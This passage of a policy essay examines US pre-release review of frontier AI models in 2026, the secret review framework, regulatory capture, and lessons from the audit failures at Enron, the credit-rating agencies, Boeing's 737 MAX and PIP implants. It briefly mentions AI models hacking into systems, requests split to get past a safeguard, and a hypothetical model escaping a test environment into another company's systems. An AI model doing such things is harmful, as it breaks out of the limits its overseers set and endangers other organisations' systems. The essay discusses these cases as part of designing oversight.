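*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) places the 30-day period before a developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", so the public may get the model even later. Agencies had 60 days to design the review and a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. The order rules out any mandatory licensing. It also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so only the president can do much if an agency neglects its duties under the order.

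#### From voluntary review to permission

On the day Trump signed, Londono of the Cato Institute warned O'Brien of the opposite danger, that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes this as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the measure removed the models from public access.

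On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval to release it generally. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the government's review is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion in June. The review's legal basis is doubtful. Just Security argued that compulsory licensing would need authority from Congress, and a Harvard Law Review essay called the export rules a "strained fit".

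The Center for American Progress accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. But if developers think a government blocks models for political reasons, its power to block them does less to encourage safety. Let *j* be the chance that the government penalises a developer that has been careful. With *q* as the chance that it catches a careless one, *F* the sanction and *G* the gain from carelessness, being careful pays only if

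(*q* − *j*) × *F* > *G*.

Suppose a blocked launch costs a developer $500 million and carelessness gains it $100 million. If the government blocks 30% of careless developers and no careful ones, carelessness costs $150 million on average, so it doesn't pay. If the government also blocks 20% of careful developers, being careful saves only $50 million, which is less than carelessness gains, and developers would do better to put their effort into pleasing the president. A government therefore has to commit itself both to acting on danger and to leaving careful developers alone.

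#### The unpublished framework

Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the agencies finished the review framework by their 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. A few details leaked. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, found that the companies that had read it were the large ones.

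On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) was the first to sign the letter, which both the Center for American Progress and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity supported. The signatories accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential, but argued that the government had a duty to disclose the standards, requirements and structure. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could strengthen those companies' position and lead to regulatory capture.

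Litigation has so far revealed very little about the framework. Protect Democracy, which published *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), sued for the framework on 1 September. The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of substance blacked out. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 30 October officials withheld another 30 records in full, including the seven-page framework.

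The government has a good reason to hide the test questions, because developers could train models to pass them, but that doesn't justify hiding who must do what and by when. In Alalawi and colleagues' model, regulators keep enforcing the rules only because users can see which regulators enforce them. In this case, even smaller developers cannot see the rules.

### Incidents and voters

The security scares of 2026 quickly changed what politicians would consider. Because of Mythos, an administration that disliked regulation ordered pre-release reviews. In May the White House had hesitated over even a voluntary review. By September, after several reports of AI models hacking into systems, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on developers (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

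Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the result to opposition to AI data centres. Politicians can respond to that opposition by blocking a data centre while leaving a testing institute short of staff. The election gives Congress a reason to act on AI, but not necessarily to fund audits.

### Capture and the loss of expertise

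Regulatory capture can happen without bribes. In the imaginary case, the flaw carries an expected harm of $500 million, or about $1.50 for each American. Few people would write a letter over $1.50. The developer could save $100 million by avoiding the repair, so it would willingly spend a few million on lobbying, and its chief executive may also be able to phone the president.

The events of May 2026 look like an example, though lobbying isn't the only possible explanation. One source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation", in which case the callers were telling him what he already thought. People in the industry also raised some reasonable objections, such as whether a 90-day review would stop companies from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to test it themselves. If the White House had published its reasons for choosing 30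 days, outsiders could judge how much the lobbying had mattered.

Political spending also has limits. Crypto and AI companies together spent $250 million on the midterm elections, but their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the following morning, according to Molly White (2026) in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

Governments' dependence on developers' knowledge may be a more lasting problem, and it grows as agencies lose their own specialists. The federal government had cut its cybersecurity workforce substantially in the 18 months before the order. An analyst quoted by PPC Land suggested that the Treasury got a leading role partly because it was one of the few departments with its expertise intact. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the US Tech Force, which the government launched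 in December 2025 to recruit technical staff, had hired only 10 people by late May. By the earlier estimate, fully assessing six developers twice a year would take about 72 specialists.

In the three-population model, losing staff amounts to raising the cost of enforcement, which can make a regulator stop enforcing the rules even when users are watching. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend that governments build their own capacity to assess large models. The NSA has more expertise than most agencies, but it has a conflict of interest, because an intelligence agency that tests how well a model can hack may also want to use the model for hacking.

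### Pre-emption and competition between jurisdictions

When the federal government does little, states can act unless federal law stops them (*pre-emption*). In December 2025, Trump signed an order against what the White House called the inconsistent and costly burden of differing state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to override those laws for three years, and the Senate draft of September would also override them.

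A single national rule would spare developers from preparing similar documents for several states, and could free scarce auditors for more useful work. But it would remove a second chance to catch a careless developer. If a state and a federal regulator each have a 20% chance of finding a breach and work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 36%. A federal regulator working alone would have to become nearly twice as likely to find a breach to match that. Congress could reduce this risk by overriding state law only where an equivalent federal duty is in force, and by letting state powers return if the federal agency misses its deadlines.

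Competition among jurisdictions can also weaken rules. A state with a tenth of the country's people might attract all the jobs at a new AI laboratory while bearing only a tenth of the damage its models cause. Like a developer, the state then has an incentive to accept risks that fall mostly on others. Alalawi and colleagues suggest modelling jurisdictions as loosely connected islands, where developers move to the ones that suit them and regulators copy their more successful neighbours. Copying can also spread stricter rules, as when Illinois and New York followed California. A jurisdiction with a large market can impose strict rules more easily, because few developers can afford to leave it.

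A developer's home government can also limit what regulators elsewhere learn. PPC Land cites people familiar with the talks as saying that when the European Commission wanted access to Mythos, Anthropic said it needed the US government's permission. They said the US government generally opposed sharing the model with other governments because it wanted to remain the dominant power in AI. The Commission announced an agreement on 1 June, but a European regulator that needs American consent to get evidence is in much the same position as an auditor who relies on the developer for access.

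#### The United States and China

American officials can cite rivalry with China to argue against almost any delay, as Trump's explanation in May showed. Even the 28 organisations that asked for the framework described keeping a lead over China as a government goal. If each government believes the other will race ahead regardless, both face the same dilemma as competing developers.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI twice in autumn 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, without describing any, while China's account stressed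 human control of AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in the written statements.

Nothing in these accounts obliges either country to audit its developers, share test results or accept inspections. An incident channel could still stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does little to reassure either side that the other's developers are being careful.

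### Ways to bind a government

A commitment in a statute lasts longer than one made by a president, because only Congress can repeal a statute. President Biden's mandatory safety tests ended on the day his successor took office, and the June order could disappear just as quickly. Deadlines also help. Officials met the June order's deadline for the review framework, but this is modest evidence because the president wanted the framework, and secrecy prevents outsiders from judging its quality. If Congress sets a deadline, a court can order an unwilling agency to meet it, though judges are poorly placed to make the agency do the work well.

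A testing institute also needs money that officials cannot easily take away after an unwelcome finding. Congress could fund it for several years at a time or through a levy on developers. The Gujarat experiment offers some indirect support, since the package that worked there included a central pool that paid for proper measurements. But a levy funds American audit inspectors, and the House still voted to abolish their board. A secure budget also pays for enforcement but does not give a regulator a reason to enforce. In the three-population model, a regulator with guaranteed funding still saves money by doing nothing, unless it can spend that money only on testing.

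The government could publish its reasons for each decision to clear, delay or block a model, with sensitive details in a confidential annex for legislators. This would let users and voters recognise a weak regulator, and help developers predict what the government will do. The case for publishing reasons is mainly theoretical, since nobody has tested it on AI regulators.

Courts have the strongest record of restraining governments. In March 2026 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, ruling that it was retaliation for protected speech. Courts help less when a government does too little or applies pressure informally. When OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, for example, there was no formal order for a judge to review. A law could require officials to record every informal request to limit a model and report it to Congress within days. The Center for American Progress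 wants mandatory disclosure and court review of any restriction on a model, and a way for Congress to override it. Legislators can also ask why an agency has done nothing, which is difficult in court, but a majority from the president's party may prefer not to.

*Mutual recognition* means that one jurisdiction accepts audits done under another's rules. It has not yet been tried for frontier AI. It would save auditors time and reduce developers' complaints about duplicated work, but it could also let developers shop for a lenient country. Suppose auditors in two jurisdictions catch 60% of serious flaws and those in a third catch 20%. If all three recognise one another's audits, a careless developer will choose the third, and the fine needed to deter a $100 million gain rises from about $167 million to $500 million. Each jurisdiction would therefore need the right to repeat a sample of foreign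 audits and to stop accepting them if they proved unreliable. Aviation authorities accept one another's certificates, but the failures of delegated aircraft certification show the risk of relying on checks that nobody repeats.

The deterrence condition also applies to reciprocal commitments between countries, but the penalty is losing the other side's cooperation instead of a fine. If secretly relaxing its rules is worth $5 billion to a government and continued cooperation is worth $20 billion, the other side needs more than a 25% chance of noticing to deter cheating. The models of binding pledges between companies suggest that such bargains can work when cheating carries a penalty, but there is no direct evidence yet from governments regulating frontier AI. China and the United States could begin with promises that are easy to check, such as reporting serious incidents within a fixed number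 of days. Many serious incidents harm people outside the developer, so a government that failed to report one would run a real risk of being caught.

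## How audit systems failed in other industries

Auditors and certifiers in finance, aviation and medicine have approved accounts, bonds, aircraft and implants that later ruined or killed people. Official inquiries then obtained emails, contracts and meeting minutes that normally stay private, so we know more about what each party stood to gain in these cases than in most audits that went well.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

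Enron, a Texas energy company, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. It had kept billions of dollars of business out of its accounts, partly through investment funds run by its own chief financial officer. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts.

Enron's executives profited from high reported earnings. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) found that they received almost $750 million in cash bonuses for 2000, when the company's net income was $975 million. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $52 million from the company that year, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Andersen's consultants had helped design some of the hidden deals that its auditors then approved.

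The SEC, the stock-market regulator, had a small staff and relied on auditors and company boards to catch fraud first. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), the SEC reviewed none of the financial reports that Enron filed after 1997. It had reason to doubt companies' financial reports, because the number that companies later had to correct rose from three in 1981 to 270 in 2001.

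Andersen recognised that Enron was a risky client and put it in its "Maximum" risk category in 1999 and 2000. In February 1999, Andersen partners told the audit committee of Enron's board that many of the company's accounting practices pushed the limits of what was acceptable. No director objected or asked for a second opinion. In February 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed the chief financial officer's conflicts of interest and described some of Enron's earnings as "intelligent gambling", but decided to keep the client. The following month, Andersen took a senior partner, Carl Bass, off Enron oversight at Enron's request.

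Enron's board committee met the company's auditors regularly, but none of the members Senate investigators interviewed had ever telephoned them. Senator Susan Collins asked the committee's former chairman whether he had known an auditor to admit being too close to management. He said he had not, because auditors who did that "would not last very long". The White House accord relies on a similar board committee to receive auditors' reports.

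#### Why Andersen's reputation did not protect investors

Andersen, Enron's auditor, had far more to lose than Enron's fees. In Multinational Monitor's *Accounting For Bad Accounting*, the legal scholar John Coffee explains that it was once irrational for an auditor to risk its reputation for a client that brought in less than 1% of its revenue. Consulting then made each client much more valuable. In *Understanding Enron*, Coffee adds that during the 1990s auditors' expected costs from lawsuits fell while their gains from going along with managers rose.

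This explains why auditors in general became more lenient, but it doesn't fully explain Andersen's decision. Even with consulting, Enron provided only about 0.6% of the firm's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. Suppose Enron was worth $100 million in future profit to Andersen and the whole firm was worth $5 billion. Approving bad accounts to keep the client would then pay only if the chance of a ruinous scandal was below 2%.

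The partner in charge of the account had different incentives. To use invented figures, if losing Enron would have cost him $3 million and the firm's collapse would have cost him $6 million, he was better off financially staying quiet unless he thought a collapse was more likely than not. The same conflict exists wherever one person's career depends on one client. An AI audit firm could have this problem with a team leader who works with only one developer, so it should not tie that person's pay to keeping the client.

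Caring about reputation can make an auditor less honest. In *The Auditor's Slippery Slope*, Corona and Randhawa model an auditor whose only motive is its reputation. They find that the longer the auditor stays, the more fraud a manager can commit and the less likely the auditor is to report it. One reason might be that if the auditor reports a fraud in its third year, people will ask why it said nothing in the first two. An AI auditor that discovers an old flaw in a model it has already approved would face the same embarrassment.

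Andersen lost its clients within months, after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and required lead partners to rotate every five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms and made board audit committees responsible for hiring auditors, though companies still pay their own auditors.

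### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs found that the agencies rated Enron's debt as a safe investment until four days before its bankruptcy. A few years later, the agencies made the same mistake with thousands of bonds backed by American mortgages.

The bank selling a bond chose the agencies that rated it and paid their fees. It could show a planned bond to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best grade, which is the same as audit shopping. A higher grade made the bond easier to sell, and rating more bonds brought the agencies more fees. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to almost $2.3 billion in 2007.

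Governments had made the grades more valuable by writing them into law. Many pension funds and money market funds could buy only bonds above a certain grade, and insurers could hold less capital against highly rated ones. These rules saved regulators from having to assess each bond themselves, but they also made a AAA grade worth paying for even if it contained no information, because it allowed a fund to buy the bond. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* concluded that the rules encouraged banks and investors to seek top grades and agencies to provide them.

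The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission said major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on the rating agencies. The agencies disregarded signs of fraud in mortgage lending. They kept awarding top grades for months after the housing market began to collapse, according to Senate findings reported by Insurance Journal (2011).

On 10 July 2007, Moody's downgraded $5.2 billion of mortgage bonds and Standard & Poor's (S&P) put $7.35 billion under review, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2014). Thousands more downgrades followed, and more than 90% of the AAA ratings given to bonds backed by risky mortgages in 2006 and 2007 eventually fell to junk. Funds that could hold only highly rated bonds had to sell the downgraded ones, which pushed prices down further.

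#### Whether competition lowered quality

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines what happened when a third agency, Fitch, challenged Moody's and S&P. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could compare industries.

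Moody's and S&P gave higher credit ratings where they faced more competition from Fitch, measured by its market share, and those ratings were worse at predicting default. Where competition was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with 2.2 times where competition was high.

Shopping for ratings probably did not cause this, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond that Fitch did. Becker and Milbourn suggest instead that competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation would bring. For example, if two agencies equally share a market worth $100 million in future profit, each has $50 million to lose. A 10% chance of exposure and ruin is enough to deter an agency from selling a generous grade for $5 million. If five agencies share the market, each has only $20 million to lose,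 so the chance must be 25% to deter the same sale.

*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) disputes the result. It found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. A later international study, described by HKUST (2023), found that the global agencies gave more inflated ratings after their market power declined. On balance, the evidence suggests that competition is harmful, but much less clearly than it does for New York's vehicle inspections. All three studies also concern company ratings, whereas the disaster came from mortgage bonds, which a few large banks repeatedly brought to the agencies. Frontier AI auditors also depend on a few large clients.

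#### What changed

The SEC barred analysts who set ratings from taking part in fee discussions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation*. In 2010, Congress ordered federal agencies to stop relying on ratings in their rules. The Senate also voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain bonds, much as Gujarat's reform assigned auditors to factories, but the final law only asked the SEC to study the idea, and banks still choose and pay the rating agencies.

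SEC rules also forbid a credit rating agency from rating a client that provides more than 10% of its annual revenue. This rule would be hard to apply to AI auditors. An auditor that worked only for the six developers in the White House accord, and earned the same from each, would get 17% of its revenue from every client. It would need other sources of income, such as a public fund.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

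Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time.

Boeing was rushing to compete with a new, fuel-efficient aircraft from Airbus. It also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed that training. Investigators from the House of Representatives, quoted by Good Morning America, found that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety. This reduced scrutiny by the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and helped Boeing avoid additional training.

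Southwest had more than 200 of the aircraft on order, so the discount alone could have cost Boeing over $200 million. The crashes cost it more than $20 billion. A company that put the chance of such a disaster at even 1% would have expected to lose as much as it gained, even without counting the deaths. The threat of ruin did little to deter Boeing, presumably because its managers did not believe a crash would happen.

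Many of the people checking the Boeing 737 MAX for the FAA were Boeing employees. Congress had told the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers, which saved public money and reduced delays for an important exporter. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people. Congress widened the delegation again in October 2018, a few weeks before the first crash.

Boeing employees could represent the FAA because they knew the aircraft better than anyone at the agency, but their careers depended on Boeing. The House committee's *Final Committee Report* cites a 2016 company survey in which 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. Boeing also controlled what the FAA learned. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and he described the result as catastrophic. Several employees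 who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

Boeing later made MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, much more powerful, and key FAA staff did not know this when they approved the aircraft. An AI developer could likewise change a model after the auditor has finished the most important tests.

The FAA also overruled the experts it still had. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that FAA managers, at Boeing's urging, had rejected safety concerns from their own technical staff. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a repair there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

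The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told reporters, "The problem is it was compliant and not safe," according to Good Morning America. The same could be true of an AI model whose developer follows a weak safety framework.

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX around the world for at least 20 months. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. In January 2024, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. The head of the FAA told senators that the agency had been too hands-off and had focused too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections. So the 2020 law had not changed how the FAA supervised Boeing's factories, although it may have improved the approval of new designs.

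### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women worldwide. For years it filled most of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel its certifier had approved. A British expert review in 2012 found that PIP implants were about twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic.

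European law let manufacturers sell the implants throughout the European Union without government approval. They instead needed approval from a *notified body*, a private certifier that they hired and a member state had authorised. PIP chose and paid the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. Manufacturers got quick access to a large market, certifiers got fees, and governments avoided both the cost of testing devices and disputes over one another's national rules.

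TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's design documents and quality control system. According to the EU's Court of Justice, it visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced every visit in advance. It did not examine the company's business records, which might have revealed purchases of the wrong silicone, and did not have any implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that his staff hid evidence of the unapproved gel before each visit.

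More visits of this kind would not have helped, because when the company can clear away the evidence before each visit, the chance of exposing the fraud stays close to zero. If eight visits had instead come as a surprise, each with a 20% chance of exposing the fraud, together they would have had an 83% chance.

Warnings came from elsewhere. American inspectors visited the factory in 2000 and found serious faults in how PIP made a different implant, one filled with salt water. French surgeons later reported unusual numbers of ruptures. The French regulator discovered the silicone fraud only in March 2010, when its own inspectors went to the factory. A court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud.

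Victims had more trouble holding the certifier to account. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, though they had to act if they saw evidence of a problem. French courts disagreed with one another for years, until an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices required certifiers to make surprise visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and to test samples. It also set stricter conditions for certifiers, and the queue for certificates grew so long that the EU postponed some deadlines to 2028. A law that abruptly raised standards for AI auditors could cause a similar backlog.

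### What the failures had in common

| | The company's hold over its checker | How the state relied on the result | What exposed the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Paid it for auditing and consulting | The SEC reviewed no reports filed after 1997 | The company's collapse |
| Mortgage bonds | Banks chose and paid the agencies | Ratings determined what many funds could buy | Mass defaults |
| 737 MAX | Employed the people doing the checks and held the test results | The FAA accepted much of their work | Two crashes |
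| PIP | Chose and paid the certifier, and knew when it would visit | A certificate opened the whole EU market | Ruptures, then a government inspection |

AI developers already have the kind of control described in the table's first column. Even METR, which took no payment for its November study of Anthropic, got its evidence through the company. The Boeing case suggests that control over information can be enough to make oversight fail, since the FAA did not depend on Boeing for its budget.

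Governments can still avoid the problem in the second column. No American law yet requires developers to obtain a private certificate before selling a frontier model. If a certificate brought immunity from lawsuits or access to government contracts, developers would want it for those benefits, as banks wanted AAA ratings. Connecticut's pilot carries less of this risk because courts may treat a certificate only as evidence. The FRONTIER Act would let officials repeat an assessment, but the FAA also had the power to examine anything it had delegated, and it lacked enough staff and the determination to use that power.

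The third column is the most worrying for AI, where a missed flaw may stay hidden for years.

These four cases cannot show how often audits fail, because inquiries investigate disasters and not the many audits that went well. They also do not prove that the shared conditions caused the failures, since most listed companies pay their own auditors and do not collapse. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence of cause because it changed the conditions for some factories but not others. The inquiries are more useful for showing how people inside these organisations justified not acting on what they knew.

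### Airline accident investigation

American airlines have a system that works fairly well for learning from accidents and near misses. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. Congress funds it and gives it the power to demand evidence, so it doesn't need an invitation from an airline or manufacturer. It has been independent of the Federal Aviation Administration's parent department since 1975 and can criticise the FAA as freely as Boeing. It cannot impose rules, so it has none of its own to defend.

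Pilots and other staff can also report mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976. The FAA had first tried to collect the reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names before sharing the information. If someone reports an unintentional breach within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a penalty. The FAA gives up some penalties so that it can learn about dangers before they cause deaths.

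Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a large American passenger airline killed more than one person. Better aircraft and training explain much of this record, and it was partly luck that both 737 MAX crashes happened abroad. Safety reports also help only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that FAA data had recorded 85 dangerously close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport in a little over three years.

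AI has only parts of such a system. California requires developers to report serious incidents, but METR investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's invitation. A public investigator with a legal right to the logs would not need the developer's permission. A neutral body could also take confidential reports from engineers, who may hesitate to speak directly to an evaluator after the dismissals at OpenAI.

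### How AI auditing differs

AI models change much faster than aircraft or implants. PIP had to break the law to sell something different from what its certifier had approved, but AI developers legitimately update their models all the time. With such frequent changes, a surprise visit every five years would be nearly useless. Brundage and colleagues instead propose that auditors review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, monitor fast-changing parts automatically, and reserve periodic in-depth assessments for things like governance and safety culture.

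Unlike TÜV Rheinland, AI auditors can also open an ordinary account and test the version customers are using at any time, without telling the developer. In the imaginary case, an auditor could check every week whether split requests still got past the safeguard. This would not reveal what engineers knew or how the company used its unreleased models, and a developer might recognise the account. But these tests cost very little, so auditors have little excuse for relying only on announced ones.

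A laboratory could have discovered PIP's fraud by testing the gel from a few implants, because it knew what the gel should contain. But much of an AI audit depends on judgement, as Andersen's work on Enron's unusual deals did, and a client can dispute a judgement more easily than a chemical analysis.

Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's revenue. An AI auditor depends far more on each client because there are so few developers. But with so few, a government with enough specialists could examine every developer in the accord each year, whereas the SEC could not read every report from thousands of companies.

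The largest difference between these four industries and AI is the possible harm. In all four, serious reform came after the disaster. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within eight months of Enron's bankruptcy, but the EU's new rules for medical devices took effect 11 years after the discovery at PIP. Investors, airlines and patients suffered terrible losses, yet the institutions survived and could change their rules. The worst AI disasters people worry about might not leave a chance to do that, and even a smaller one could do damage on the scale of the financial crisis before anyone revised an audit standard.

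AI regulators therefore need to treat near misses as seriously as other industries have treated disasters. After one crash, the FAA had an estimate that 15 more would follow, and still decided it could wait for a software update. A government could avoid making that decision under pressure by specifying in advance which incidents would automatically lead to a model's suspension and who could lift it. One such incident could be a model escaping from a test environment into another company's systems. Some suspensions would be unnecessary, and developers would object to them.
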